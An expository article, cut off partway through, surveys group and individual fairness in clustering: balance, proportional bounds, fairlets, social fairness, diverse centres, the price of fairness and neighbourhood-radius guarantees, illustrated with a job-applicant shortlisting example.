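# Group fairness and individual fairness in unsupervised learning, and when sensitive attributes can be left out

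## What fairness can mean when data have no labels

Unsupervised learning is machine learning on data without labels. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer (the borrower repaid, the scan shows a tumour), and an algorithm learns to reproduce those answers. An unsupervised algorithm gets records without answers and finds structure in them. For example, it may group similar records, summarise each record or list the records that look odd. Companies and public bodies use these results to make decisions about people, so it matters whether the results are fair.

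Most researchers use "fairness" to mean one of two things. *Group fairness* restricts how outcomes are distributed across groups defined by *sensitive attributes*, which are personal characteristics, such as sex, ethnicity or religion, that should not lead decision-makers to treat people unequally. *Individual fairness* requires that similar individuals get similar outcomes, or that each individual gets a stated guarantee. Researchers first developed both ideas for classification, such as a university's decision to admit or reject an applicant, so the ideas need some adapting for unlabelled data.

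### Clustering

Most research on fairness in unsupervised learning concerns clustering. A clustering algorithm divides records into clusters whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the other records. Two records resemble each other if the distance between them is small. The analyst chooses how to measure distance, for example as the kilometres between two homes or a weighted count of the differences between two CVs. Many methods also pick a *cluster centre* for each cluster, a point that represents the cluster and that someone may use to make decisions about its members.

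In the usual formulation the analyst fixes a number *k* and looks for a set *S* of at most *k* centres, together with an assignment φ that sends each point *j* to a centre φ(*j*). Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, set out the three standard objectives:

$$\text{k-center:}\quad \min_{S,\varphi}\ \max_{j}\ d(j,\varphi(j))$$

$$\text{k-median:}\quad \min_{S,\varphi}\ \sum_{j} d(j,\varphi(j))$$

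$$\text{k-means:}\quad \min_{S,\varphi}\ \sum_{j} d(j,\varphi(j))^2$$

k-center minimizes the longest distance from any point to its centre. k-median minimizes the sum of the distances (or, equivalently, their average), and k-means minimizes the sum of the squared distances, so that one long distance counts more than several short ones that add up to the same length.

K-center, k-median and k-means can place a centre in very different positions. Suppose nine people live at kilometre 0 of a straight road, one person lives at kilometre 10, and a single centre can go anywhere. Under k-center it goes to kilometre 5, and nobody travels more than 5 km. Under k-median it goes to kilometre 0, and the person at kilometre 10 travels the entire total of 10 km. Under k-means it goes to kilometre 1, the average position. Choosing among the three is already a moral choice of sorts. Dickerson and colleagues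 point out that k-center matches the view, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that an outcome should be judged by the position of the worst-off person, while k-median matches the utilitarian view that it should be judged by the sum over everyone.

Finding the best solution is computationally intractable in general for all three objectives, so practitioners use approximations. The Stanford teaching slides *Unsupervised Learning* describe the usual procedure for k-means. It assigns points to clusters at random, computes the mean of each cluster, moves every point to the cluster with the nearest mean, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The k-means objective never increases, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best. On one simulated data set, six random starts ended in three different solutions. When the points are people, a person's cluster can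 therefore depend on the random start.

Representation learning, another unsupervised task, replaces each record with a shorter list of numbers that keeps most of the variation in the data. Anomaly detection, also called outlier detection, picks out the few records that differ most from the rest, for example to find fraudulent payments or network intrusions.

### Two uses of clustering: locating facilities and analysing data

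The same three formulas serve two different purposes. In facility location, a branch of operations research, the points are people and the centres are hospitals, schools or fire stations. Distance is then a burden on those people, and the aim is to make it small. In *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019) consider a county that must place *k* hospitals. They object to the k-center solution because a hospital in a dense district would be overused, and because people in town and country have different ideas of a reasonable journey. Expecting a hospital within a mile may be reasonable in a city but unrealistic in a rural area.

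In data analysis, the points are records about people, and distance measures how unlike two records are, not how far anyone has to travel. The analyst wants to find structure in the data, and Dickerson and colleagues stress that the clustering objective is only a proxy for that. A clustering that scores better on the objective is not necessarily more useful. How the result affects people depends on how someone later uses it.

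A short distance to the centre is good for a person in both settings. It means a shorter trip to a hospital, while in data records it means that the centre describes the person better, which matters if someone will use the centre to make decisions about everyone around it.

### What goes missing without labels

A supervised model has a clear measure of success, its expected error on new cases. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman write in the *Unsupervised Learning* chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* that unsupervised methods have no such measure, so "effectiveness is a matter of opinion and cannot be verified directly".

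Ben-David (2018) notes in *Clustering* that the usual description of clustering contains two requirements, that similar points should share a cluster and that all members of a cluster should be similar. These can conflict. If points sit close together along a long line, for example, the first requirement puts them all in one cluster, but the points at opposite ends have little in common. Different algorithms handle this conflict differently and can produce drastically different clusterings of the same data. Ben-David concludes that the right choice depends on the task. Someone removing duplicate patient records must above all avoid merging different patients, while someone drawing school districts wants them to be similar in size.

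Unlabelled data have no correct answers to count errors against, so an auditor cannot compare error rates between groups. An auditor of a lending model, for example, can compare the shares of creditworthy women and creditworthy men whom the model rejects only if the data record who turned out to be creditworthy. *Whither Fair Clustering?* (Deepak P, 2020) points out that labelled data contain a history of past decisions, including how often each group succeeded, and that research on fair classification has drawn heavily on this history.

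Unsupervised learning often has no favourable outcome either. Admission is better than refusal, but cluster 7 is neither better nor worse than cluster 12 until someone attaches a consequence to it. Anyone writing a fairness rule must therefore first define a person's outcome, and there are several possible definitions.

- The cluster the person joins. This matters when each cluster gets its own treatment, such as a school place or an advertisement for jobs at a certain level of pay.
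- The person's distance to the cluster centre. In facility location this is the natural choice.
- How well the cluster as a whole represents the person. Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern (2020), in *A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering*, imagine a company that sends the same coupons to every customer in a cluster. A customer placed among people with quite different tastes gets coupons of little use to her.
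- Whether the algorithm flags the person. This is the one case where the bad outcome is usually plain. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, mention a higher car insurance quote for people with unusual travel patterns, and police stops of people who look "suspicious".

Dickerson and colleagues write what person *j* gains from a clustering as a function of both the distance *d*(*j*, φ(*j*)) and the outcome attached to the cluster, with a different function for each person because people want different things. A rule about one of these does not constrain the other. The word "representative" also has two readings here, as Venkatasubramanian (2020) observes in *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*. A cluster can be representative because its mix of people reflects the population or because its centre lies close to the people assigned to it, and neither property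 implies the other.

### Similar treatment and even distribution

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, a paper on classification that reached print in 2012. Their classifier *M* may use chance, so it gives each individual *x* a probability distribution over outcomes, *M*(*x*). A *similarity metric* *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two individuals are for the task at hand. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of individuals,

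$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The difference between what may happen to two people can be no larger than the difference between the people themselves.

One choice for *D* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. Suppose one applicant has a 70% chance of an interview and another has a 60% chance. Their chances of an interview differ by 0.1, as do their chances of no interview, so the total variation distance is 0.1. This satisfies the rule only if the applicants are at least 0.1 apart under the metric. If they are at distance zero, their chances must be equal.

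A classifier that gives everyone the same probability of each outcome always satisfies the fairness condition, so the condition alone does not determine which classifier to use. Dwork and colleagues therefore choose, among the classifiers that meet it, the one that serves the decision-maker best, and they show that a linear program can find it efficiently. Their method takes the metric as given. They want the metric to be public and open to dispute, perhaps set by a regulator, and they concede that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

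The definition is awkward for clustering because it relies on chance, whereas ordinary clustering assigns each person to a cluster deterministically. If two people land in clusters with different consequences, the total variation distance between their outcomes is 1, the maximum, however alike they are. Nearly every border between clusters separates some pair of similar people. Researchers on clustering have mostly turned to other guarantees, for example that everyone has a centre reasonably near, or that each person's average distance to their own cluster is no greater than to any other.

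Dwork and colleagues describe a form of group fairness called *statistical parity*, under which the people who receive any given outcome have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, applied this to clustering by requiring each protected class to have roughly equal representation in every cluster. If 40% of the people in the data are women, about 40% of each cluster should be women. They based this requirement on the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which covers decisions that disproportionately affect one protected class even when nobody used the protected attribute to make them. In anomaly detection, the corresponding rule is that the people flagged should include the same proportion of each group as the data set. Deepak P and Abraham defend this rule against the objection that groups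 may differ in how often they behave unusually. They argue that people do not choose their sex or ethnicity, so the inconvenience of being flagged should not depend on either.

Checking a tally of this kind requires knowing who belongs to which group. But the formula of Dwork and colleagues has no term for group membership, and recent work such as *UniFair* (2026) still describes individual fairness as holding "regardless of group membership". Whether one can leave out sensitive attributes in practice depends on what goes into the metric.

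In *Representativity Fairness in Clustering*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) associate individual fairness with process, which should treat like cases consistently, and group fairness with outcomes. They compare this with two ideas of justice from classical Indian jurisprudence that the economist Amartya Sen has discussed: *niti*, roughly correct procedure, and *nyaya*, roughly justice as people experience it. The contrast is helpful but rather loose, because the inequality above is itself a condition on outcomes, or at least on their probabilities. Deepak P and Abraham also acknowledge that other scholars have criticised the dichotomy. The two kinds of fairness differ more clearly in what they guarantee. Kleindessner and colleagues note that a guarantee about group statistics does not protect any particular person. For example, profiles of women may be equally common in every cluster, and the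 clustering may still be a poor one for a given woman.

Work on unlabelled data started later than work on classification. Chierichetti and colleagues first presented fair clustering in 2017, and *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) traces this line of research to their paper. Jung and colleagues followed in 2019 with a guarantee for every person, and Kleindessner and colleagues and Deepak P and Abraham made their own proposals in 2020. Basic points about individual fairness in this setting are still unsettled. Under a guarantee published earlier in 2026 for one type of algorithm, every client would have a facility within a set radius at no more than twice the lowest possible cost. In November 2026, Dabas, Khuller and Maiti proved in *Individually Fair Facility Location* that no efficient algorithm of that type can meet this guarantee unless P = NP, which very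 few computer scientists believe.

### A worked case: shortlisting job applicants

Deepak P describes a use of clustering in which both kinds of unfairness can arise. An employer, perhaps a government department in a populous country, receives far more applications for a post than its staff can read, and uses clustering to help process them.

1. An algorithm clusters the applications, using a similarity measure relevant to the job. There may be hundreds of clusters.
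2. For each cluster a recruiter reads one representative application. This could be the *medoid*, the application with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster.
3. The recruiter decides to shortlist it, reject it or scrutinise it further, and applies that verdict to the whole cluster.
4. Staff read the applications marked for further scrutiny one by one, or cluster them again if there are too many.

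With 20,000 applications and 400 clusters, the recruiter reads 400 documents, and each reading settles the fate of fifty people on average.

Now suppose that the algorithm groups applications with long career breaks, even though the data have no column for sex. One cluster of fifty contains 45 women, many of whom took time off to raise children. The recruiter reads only the representative application, dislikes the employment gap and rejects the whole cluster, turning away 45 women and five men. This is the group harm, because decisions about gender-skewed clusters implicitly become decisions about gender, as Deepak P warns. Any stereotype the recruiter holds also affects all fifty applicants at once.

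A cluster of mostly women does not necessarily skew the shortlist, because the recruiter may make the same decision about a cluster of mostly men. Deepak P points out that only the make-up of the final shortlist matters here, and that requiring the right proportions in each of several hundred clusters is stricter than the employer needs. The strict rule is still attractive because the algorithm runs before anybody knows which clusters the recruiter will pick. If every cluster is 40% women, the shortlist will be 40% women whichever clusters are picked.

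The same process can also harm individual applicants, whatever their sex. With few clusters and many applications, some clusters will be large and mixed. An applicant with several years in a related trade may land at the edge of a cluster of beginners because no other centre is closer to her. If the recruiter reads a beginner's application as the cluster's representative and rejects it, perhaps rightly, the experienced applicant is rejected too. Everyone in the cluster gets the same verdict, but it suits people near the representative much better than people far from it. Deepak P and Abraham call this representativity unfairness. They attribute it to the clustering rather than to the recruiter's reading, so they want the clustering algorithm to correct it. A rule about proportions would not help this applicant, because her cluster could contain exactly the right share of women and the recruiter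 would still judge her on a beginner's application.

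## Setting and enforcing group proportions in clusters

An algorithm cannot enforce a rule such as "women should make up about 40% of every cluster" until someone decides how far a cluster's proportion may differ from 40%. The algorithm then has to find a good clustering within that limit.

### Balance and bounds

In the data that Chierichetti and colleagues study, everyone belongs to one of two groups, red or blue. They define the *balance* of a set of people *Y* as

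$$\text{balance}(Y)=\min\left(\frac{\#\text{red}(Y)}{\#\text{blue}(Y)},\ \frac{\#\text{blue}(Y)}{\#\text{red}(Y)}\right)$$

A set with equal numbers of each colour has balance 1, and a set with only one colour has balance 0. The balance of a clustering is the balance of its least balanced cluster. No clustering can have a higher balance than the whole data set, so the analyst sets the minimum at or below that level.

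The more general *proportional representation constraint* gives each group *h* a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on its share of every cluster:

$$l_h\,|C_i| \;\le\; |C_i^h| \;\le\; u_h\,|C_i|$$

Here |*C*ᵢ| is the number of people in cluster *i*, and |*C*ᵢʰ| is the number of them in group *h*. Dickerson and colleagues suggest bounds close to the group's share of the data, for example 0.4 and 0.6 for a group that makes up half of it.

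A cluster of four red and two blue people, drawn from a population that is half red and half blue, has a balance of 2/4 = 0.5, so it meets a minimum balance of 0.5. But its red share is 0.67 and its blue share is 0.33, so it violates a rule that each group's share must be between 0.4 and 0.6. With two groups, that rule is equivalent to a minimum balance of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

The balance formula gives the same result whichever group is larger, so when groups differ in size, it can miss a cluster where the smaller group is heavily overrepresented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are women. The data have balance 1/9, and the analyst requires each cluster to have at least half of that, 1/18 or about 0.056. One cluster holds 45 women and 5 men, and the other holds 55 women and 895 men. Their balances are 0.11 and 0.061, so both pass, although nearly half the women are in a cluster that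 is 90% female and that a recruiter might reject as a whole. An upper bound of 20% on the share of women in each cluster would prevent this. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, use both lower and upper bounds, which they call "minority protection" and "restricted dominance".

### Which attributes, how many and how tight

The formulas work for any label, so the analyst has to turn to law or ethics to determine which attributes deserve protection. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, by Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, tests its methods on several data sets. Most describe people and use sex or marital status as the sensitive attribute, but one consists of sensor readings from a water treatment plant, and its "protected groups" are readings from normal operation and readings from cyber attacks.

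People also belong to several groups at once. Bera and colleagues allow for this by counting an older African-American woman towards the bounds for her age group, her ethnicity and her sex. Even with these separate bounds, a cluster can be half women and half African-American without containing any African-American women. To prevent this, an analyst must add African-American women as a group with its own bounds. The number of such combinations grows quickly (two sexes, five ethnicities and four age bands give 40), and small groups may have too few members to meet their bounds. Any lower bound above zero requires at least one member in each cluster, so an employer who sorts 20,000 applications into 400 clusters cannot meet such a bound exactly for a group with 300 applicants.

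How tight to make the bounds is also a matter of judgement. Chierichetti and colleagues relate balance to the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which compares the rates at which an employer selects members of different groups. In a population split evenly between two groups, a minimum balance of 0.8 keeps each group between 44% and 56% of every cluster. This is not a fixed legal limit. Bera and colleagues note that a disproportionate outcome is illegal in the United States only if the decision-maker cannot justify it. Many researchers set a margin relative to each group's share of the data. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) uses a margin of 20% of that share either way, so a group with 40% of the data may make up between 32% and 48% of a cluster.

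### Fairlets

Ordinary clustering algorithms assign each person to the nearest centre. Under a rule on group proportions this may be impossible, because the people nearest a centre may all belong to one group. Some of them must then be assigned to a centre farther away, and the algorithm has to select which ones.

Chierichetti and colleagues avoid this problem by enforcing the rule before clustering. They split the data into *fairlets*, very small sets that already meet the rule, and then put everyone in a fairlet in the same cluster. For perfect balance, each fairlet contains one red and one blue person.

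1. Pair every red person with a blue person so that the longest distance within any pair is as short as possible.
2. Pick one member of each pair to represent it.
3. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives.
4. Put everyone in the same cluster as their representative.

Suppose three red people live at kilometres 0, 4 and 20 of a road, and three blue people live at kilometres 1, 6 and 23. The analyst wants two clusters. The best red-blue pairs are 0 with 1, 4 with 6, and 20 with 23. If the red people represent the pairs, an ordinary clustering algorithm groups 0 with 4 and leaves 20 alone. The final clusters are {0, 1, 4, 6} and {20, 23}, each half red and half blue. Clusters formed this way are always balanced because a union of balanced sets is balanced.

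To find the pairs, the algorithm connects every red person to every blue person within some distance τ and checks whether it can pair everyone using only those connections. It searches for the smallest τ that works. If the analyst asks for a lower balance of 1/*t*, a fairlet contains one person of one colour and up to *t* of the other. The algorithm then solves a *minimum-cost flow* problem, in which it routes units through a network to minimise the total weight of the links they use, without exceeding any link's capacity.

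Each person's distance to their final centre is at most their distance to their representative plus the representative's distance to that centre. Chierichetti and colleagues use this to bound how much pairing can worsen the clustering. For k-center, the largest distance from a person to their centre is at most three times that of the best fair clustering under perfect balance, and four times under a balance of 1/*t*. For k-median, the total distance is at most about *t* + 2.73 times that of the best fair clustering. This factor is under 4 for perfect balance but nearly 12 when *t* is 9, as for a minority of 10%. They also prove that finding the best fairlets is computationally intractable once *t* is 3 or more.

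"Fair Clustering Through Fairlets" tested the method on samples of 600 to 1,000 records from a US census, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and a set of diabetes patients, requiring a balance of at least 0.5. In four of the six tests, ordinary algorithms produced clusters containing only one group when the number of clusters was large. Fairlets prevented this but left records farther from their cluster centres. The method's main weakness is that adding clusters reduces these distances only to a limit set by the distances within fairlets, because extra centres cannot separate dissimilar records that have already been paired.

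### Choosing centres first and assigning people afterwards

Bera and colleagues reverse the order. They run any ordinary clustering algorithm, keep its centres, discard its assignment of people to centres, and look for the new assignment that minimises the clustering objective within the bounds on group proportions. The algorithm that chooses the centres does not need group labels.

It is not obvious that centres chosen this way will do, but a short argument shows that they cannot be very bad. Take the best fair clustering, which may use quite different centres. For a person *v*, let *f* be their centre in that clustering, let *g* be the chosen centre nearest to *f*, and let *c* be the chosen centre nearest to *v*. Now send *v* to *g*. Since *g* is at least as close to *f* as *c* is,

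$$d(v,g)\le d(v,f)+d(f,g)\le d(v,f)+d(f,c)\le 2\,d(v,f)+d(v,c)$$

Everyone assigned to centre *f* moves to *g* together, so each new cluster is a union of fair clusters and its group shares stay within the bounds. Adding up the distances shows that the new clustering's objective value is at most twice that of the best fair clustering plus that of the ordinary one. If the ordinary algorithm's objective value is never more than ρ times its optimum, the best fair assignment to its centres has a value at most ρ + 2 times the fair optimum. In experiments, Bera and colleagues found values at most 15% above the optimum.

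The argument proves that a good assignment exists, and the algorithm still has to find one. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* describes how to do this for k-center with a *linear program*, a problem with linear constraints that computers can solve efficiently when the unknowns may be fractions. The unknown *x*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of person *j* that goes to centre *i*. For a given maximum distance *R*, the constraints are

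$$\sum_i x_{ij}=1,\qquad l_h\sum_j x_{ij}\le\sum_{j\in h}x_{ij}\le u_h\sum_j x_{ij},\qquad x_{ij}=0\ \text{ if } d(i,j)>R$$

so that the fractions of each person add up to one, every group's share of every centre stays within the bounds, and nobody goes farther than *R*. The algorithm searches for the smallest *R* that allows a solution.

The linear program's solution may split a person between centres, so the last step assigns each person to just one. The algorithm builds a network in which one unit of flow goes from each person to a node for their group at some centre, then to the centre itself, then to a common end point. The flow through each group node and each centre must lie between the linear program's figure rounded down and that figure rounded up. If the program gave a centre 8.5 people, 3.4 of them blue, the centre must get eight or nine people, three or four of them blue. The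 fractional solution is a flow within these limits, and because the limits are whole numbers, a whole-number flow must also exist by a standard theorem. Each person goes to a centre where the program had already placed at least part of them, so *R* does not increase.

Rounding may violate the bounds slightly. If three people in a cluster of nine are blue, the cluster is 0.6 short of a 40% lower bound, which requires 3.6 blue people. Dickerson and colleagues prove that no cluster misses a bound by more than two people. A miss of two hardly matters in a cluster of 500, but it can change the proportions substantially in a cluster of six. Bera and colleagues use a different rounding method that also handles overlapping groups. It misses a bound by at most three people when the groups are separate and by at most 4Δ + 3 when one person can belong to Δ groups, which makes 11 if people are counted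 by both sex and ethnicity. In their tests, the miss almost never exceeded three.

### Recent algorithms

If the original centres are kept, a centre that suited its nearest neighbours may be badly placed for the people the rule assigns to it. In *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, published in May 2026, Mantuano and colleagues let the centres move. Their methods repeat the two steps of ordinary k-means, except that the assignment of people to centres must respect a balance rule. The required balance in every cluster is (1 − λ) times the balance of the data, where λ is the tolerance. For data with a balance of 0.47, a tolerance of 10% requires a balance of 0.42 in every cluster.

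The three versions differ in how they assign people.

- MPFC solves an exact assignment problem each time. It can handle several sensitive attributes and up to about 100,000 records.
- MS-FlowFC sends the largest group to its nearest centres, and works out from the result how many members of the next group each centre must and may take. A flow algorithm assigns them, and the method continues with the next group. This works for only one attribute at a time.
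- S-MPFC first merges similar records into batches (100 of them in the tests), counts the members of each group in every batch and assigns whole batches.

Enforcing group proportions involves a trade-off between speed and clustering quality. On 2.46 million US census records, with ten clusters and a required balance of 0.9, S-MPFC took about three seconds per run, and its clustering objective (lower is better) was 26% higher than without a balance requirement. MS-FlowFC took nearly eight minutes, and its objective was 11% higher. A fast version of fairlets took 14 minutes, and its objective was 37% higher.

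Other methods add fairness to the objective as a penalty. *Interpretable Fair Clustering* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a decision tree whose branches are simple conditions on people's features, so anyone can see why a person is in a given cluster. The penalty for a cluster is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the cluster and its share of the data. For the cluster of four red and two blue people, this is 0.17 + 0.17, or about 0.33. With several attributes, the penalty is a weighted average over them. This method handles many attributes easily but doesn't guarantee any bounds on the groups' shares. Because the penalty depends only on shares, a cluster of six people counts as much as a cluster of 600 with the same shares.

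Some methods give the analyst more control over this trade-off than others. Mantuano and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses a weight to shift emphasis from clustering cost to fairness. On 5,000 bank customers in 15 clusters, the balance was 0.02 at a weight of 0, fell to 0 at weights of 0.5 and 1.5, and rose to 0.15 at a weight of 2. Between the lowest and highest weights, the cost rose from 97 to 202. Their own MPFC method reached the same balance of 0.15 at a cost of 98. This is only one competitor on one data set, but it suggests that an analyst who has to meet a stated limit should write it as a constraint.

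Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (September 2026), in *Multi-View Fair Clustering Guided by Cross-View Sensitive Information Discrepancy*, cluster people described in several ways, for instance by text and by images. They estimate how strongly each description depends on the sensitive attribute. During training, they pull the more dependent descriptions towards the less dependent ones and penalise differences between groups in the average probability of joining a cluster. Like every method above, this one needs a group label for each person, which an organisation may not have.

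### Social fairness and diverse centres

Proportions protect a group from a bad decision about a cluster in which it is concentrated, but they do nothing about its members' distances to their centres. *Social fairness* is a rule about those distances. In place of the usual total cost, the algorithm minimises the average cost of the worst-off group:

$$\min_{S,\varphi}\ \max_{h}\ \frac{1}{|C^h|}\sum_{j\in C^h} d(j,\varphi(j))^p$$

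where *C*ʰ is everyone in group *h*, and *p* is 1 for k-median and 2 for k-means. Recall the road with nine people at kilometre 0, one at kilometre 10 and a single centre, and suppose that the nine form one group and the tenth person another. K-median puts the centre at kilometre 0, which gives the groups average distances of 0 and 10 km. Social fairness puts it at kilometre 5, and both averages become 5 km.

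The social fairness rule ignores who shares a cluster with whom. A socially fair clustering may put all members of one group in the clusters that later get the worst treatment, as Dickerson and colleagues show in their 2024 paper *Fair Clustering*. Averages can also hide disparities within clusters. Suppose two clusters have equal size and make-up. Women are on average 2 units from the centre in one and 8 in the other, and for men it is the other way round. Both groups average 5, so they are equally well served under the rule, although in each cluster one group is on average four times as far from the centre as the other. Simoes, P and MacCarthaigh (2022), in *Cluster-level Group Representativity Fairness in k-means Clustering*, object to social fairness for this reason, arguing that people usually make decisions cluster by cluster, so a good result in one cluster does not make up for a bad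 one elsewhere. They instead minimise the sum, across clusters, of the average cost for each cluster's worst-off group.

*Diverse centres* requires the number of centres from each group to fall between set limits, usually close to the group's share of the population. The idea comes from data summarisation, where the centres are the examples a reader sees. If 40% of applicants are women and a recruiter reads 400 representative applications, about 160 of these should come from women. The rule makes sense only when the centres are actual people in the data, because a k-means centre is an average and has no sex or ethnicity.

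Requiring diverse centres prevents a summary that leaves a group out, but it doesn't control who is in each cluster. A woman's application might represent a cluster of men while most women are in clusters represented by a man's application. In *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering*, Dickerson and colleagues clustered 20,000 US census records and required only that the centres be diverse by sex. The objective value hardly rose, but the clusters sometimes missed the proportional bounds by more than five times as much as a clustering without any fairness rule.

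An algorithm can start from a clustering that meets proportional bounds and then choose centres that meet the group quotas. If the lower bounds are above zero, every cluster has members of every group, so the algorithm can pick centres of whichever groups it needs from inside the existing clusters, and split any cluster from which it takes more than one. Two members of a cluster are never farther apart than twice its radius, so the k-center objective at most doubles, and each new cluster misses the proportional bounds by at most two people. Turning a clustering with diverse centres into one with the right proportions, however, can raise the objective by any factor. An algorithm that combines the two rules must also assign people to every centre, because otherwise it could meet a group's quota with centres that represent nobody.

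An auditor can check proportional bounds from a table of how many people from each group are in each cluster, and diverse centres from a list of the groups the centres belong to. Neither check involves distances, so the auditor does not have to see anyone's CV or accept the employer's way of measuring similarity. Social fairness, by contrast, depends on average distances, so changing how distance is measured can change which group is worst off. An auditor cannot tell from the first two checks whether the clustering is good, because assigning people at random would also give roughly the right proportions in every large cluster. Measuring quality requires distances, and on some data any clustering that satisfies the proportions is far from optimal for social fairness.

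### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the usual measure of how much a rule worsens the best possible clustering. It is the cost of the best clustering that meets the rule divided by the cost of the best clustering without the rule. (Chierichetti and colleagues use the inverse ratio.) A price of 1 means that the rule does not raise the minimum cost.

Mantuano and colleagues report results for 40,004 customers of a Portuguese bank, with marital status (married or single) as the sensitive attribute. The balance of the data is 0.47. The clustering objective values below are sums of squared distances.

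| Clusters | No rule (balance) | MPFC, 1% tolerance | MPFC, 30% tolerance | Fairlets, 1% tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,396 (0.46) | 2,397 | 2,396 | 2,426 |
| 5 | 1,326 (0.10) | 1,389 | 1,361 | 1,831 |
| 10 | 824 (0.09) | 951 | 890 | 1,525 |
| 15 | 678 (0.07) | 810 | 741 | 1,488 |

With two clusters, the rule barely raises the clustering objective, because ordinary clustering already produces nearly the right proportions. With 15 clusters, it raises the objective by about 19% at a tolerance of 1% and by about 9% at a tolerance of 30%. Because the objective uses squared distances, a 19% rise means that a typical customer is about 9% farther from the centre. Without the rule, one group outnumbers the other by about 14 to 1 in some cluster, so on these data the rule changes the proportions greatly with a modest loss of quality.

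The last column shows how much the result depends on the algorithm. With fairlets, the same rule appears to more than double the clustering objective, but most of that increase comes from pairing points early rather than from fairness. All the figures come from the best solutions found within a time limit. Better ones may exist, so the true ratios could be lower or higher.

The data matter at least as much. Mantuano and colleagues also generated two sets of 21 points, each with three groups of seven, and asked for three clusters with equal shares of every group. When all the groups came from the same distribution, this requirement raised the clustering cost by about 1%, from 1.157 to 1.173. When each group had its own distribution, the cost rose by a factor of 3.3, from 0.868 to 2.859. An exact solver confirmed that no fair clustering had a lower cost in either case.

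Enforcing group proportions can increase the distance people travel to their cluster centres by an arbitrarily large factor. Imagine two distant towns of 50 people each, one entirely red and the other entirely blue, with everyone in a town living at practically the same spot. With a centre in each town, nobody travels any real distance. If each cluster must be half red and half blue, somebody has to travel to the other town. The factor is then the distance between the towns divided by almost nothing, and it grows without limit as the towns move apart. Looser bounds on the proportions may not help. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* proves that the factor remains unbounded even if clusters may miss the bounds by a number of people proportional to the average cluster size. In the example, allowing each cluster to miss by 24 people would still force someone to travel to the other town.

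Requiring diverse centres can worsen a clustering just as much. Suppose there are three centres to place among three towns, two entirely blue and the third half red and half green. If each colour must supply a centre, the red and green centres must both be in the third town, so one of the blue towns gets none. Social fairness can also greatly increase the k-median objective. If 99 people live at kilometre 0 and the sole member of another group lives at kilometre 10, moving the centre from kilometre 0 to kilometre 5 raises the total distance from 10 to 500 km, a factor of 50.

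The price of fairness is also a ratio of totals, so it does not show how the added cost is divided among groups. In *Fair Clustering*, Dickerson and colleagues construct data with two optimal clusterings that satisfy the same proportions at about the same cost. One assigns mostly red people to distant centres, and the other assigns mostly blue people to them. They note that researchers almost never measure the increase in cost for each group separately.

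## Guaranteeing everyone a nearby cluster centre

Group rules can leave a particular person far from every centre because they measure shares or averages across a group. *Neighbourhood fairness*, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2019, guarantees each person a limit on their own distance to the nearest centre. It is the most studied individual fairness rule for clustering.

### The neighbourhood radius

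Jung and colleagues base how near a centre a person may expect on the population density around that person, because a reasonable journey is longer in the country than in town. If *k* centres serve *n* people, each centre serves *n*/*k* people on average. A person might therefore reasonably hope for a centre no farther away than the farthest of the *n*/*k* people nearest to her, counting herself.

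The *neighbourhood radius* of person *i*, written NR(*i*), is the radius of the smallest ball (on a map, a filled circle) around *i* that holds at least *n*/*k* of the *n* people. In a county with 500,000 residents and 100 centres, it is the distance from a person that takes in the nearest 5,000 residents, which might be a few hundred metres in a dense district and 15 km in farmland.

Bateni, Epasto and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Algorithm for Individually Fair K-means Clustering*, justify the same radius by imagining that the *k* centres are drawn at random from the population. Any set of *n*/*k* people would then contain one centre on average. The rule is stricter than a random draw, which would leave about 37% of such sets with no centre when there are many centres.

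The *fairness factor* of a set of centres *S* is the worst ratio between anyone's distance to the nearest centre, *d*(*i*, *S*), and their neighbourhood radius:

$$\alpha(S)=\max_i \frac{d(i,S)}{NR(i)}$$

At factor 1 everyone has a centre within their radius, and at factor 2 within twice their radius. The radius is zero if *n*/*k* people live at the same spot. The ratio then counts as 1 if the spot has a centre and as infinite if not. Jung and colleagues allow centres only where people in the data live.

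Suppose six people live along a road at kilometres −100, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 100, and there are three centres to place, so *n*/*k* is 2. The people at 0 and 1 live in pairs, so each has a radius of zero. The person at −100 has a radius of 100 km, and the person at 100 has one of 99 km.

K-center, k-median and k-means put two centres at −100 and 100 and the third at either 0 or 1. If the third goes to 0, the two people at 1 must travel 1 km although their radius is zero, so the fairness factor is infinite. Centres at 0 and 1 alone give a factor of 1, because the pairs don't travel and the two outlying people travel exactly their radius. The third centre can then go to −100, so the person there doesn't have to travel either.

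The total distance is 99 km, compared with 2 km under k-median, so the price of fairness is about 50, and it grows without limit as *x* grows. The example also shows how much depends on measuring distance relative to density. By that measure, the standard solution treats some people "infinitely" badly, but they walk only 1 km, while the fair solution makes someone else travel 99 km. Anyone who thinks the remote resident has the stronger claim to a nearby centre should prefer k-center here.

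### A greedy algorithm and its proof

Jung and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves a factor of 2 on any data whose distances obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

1. Compute everyone's neighbourhood radius and mark everyone as a candidate.
2. Place a centre at the candidate with the smallest radius.
3. Remove every candidate whose distance to the new centre is at most their own radius plus the centre's radius.
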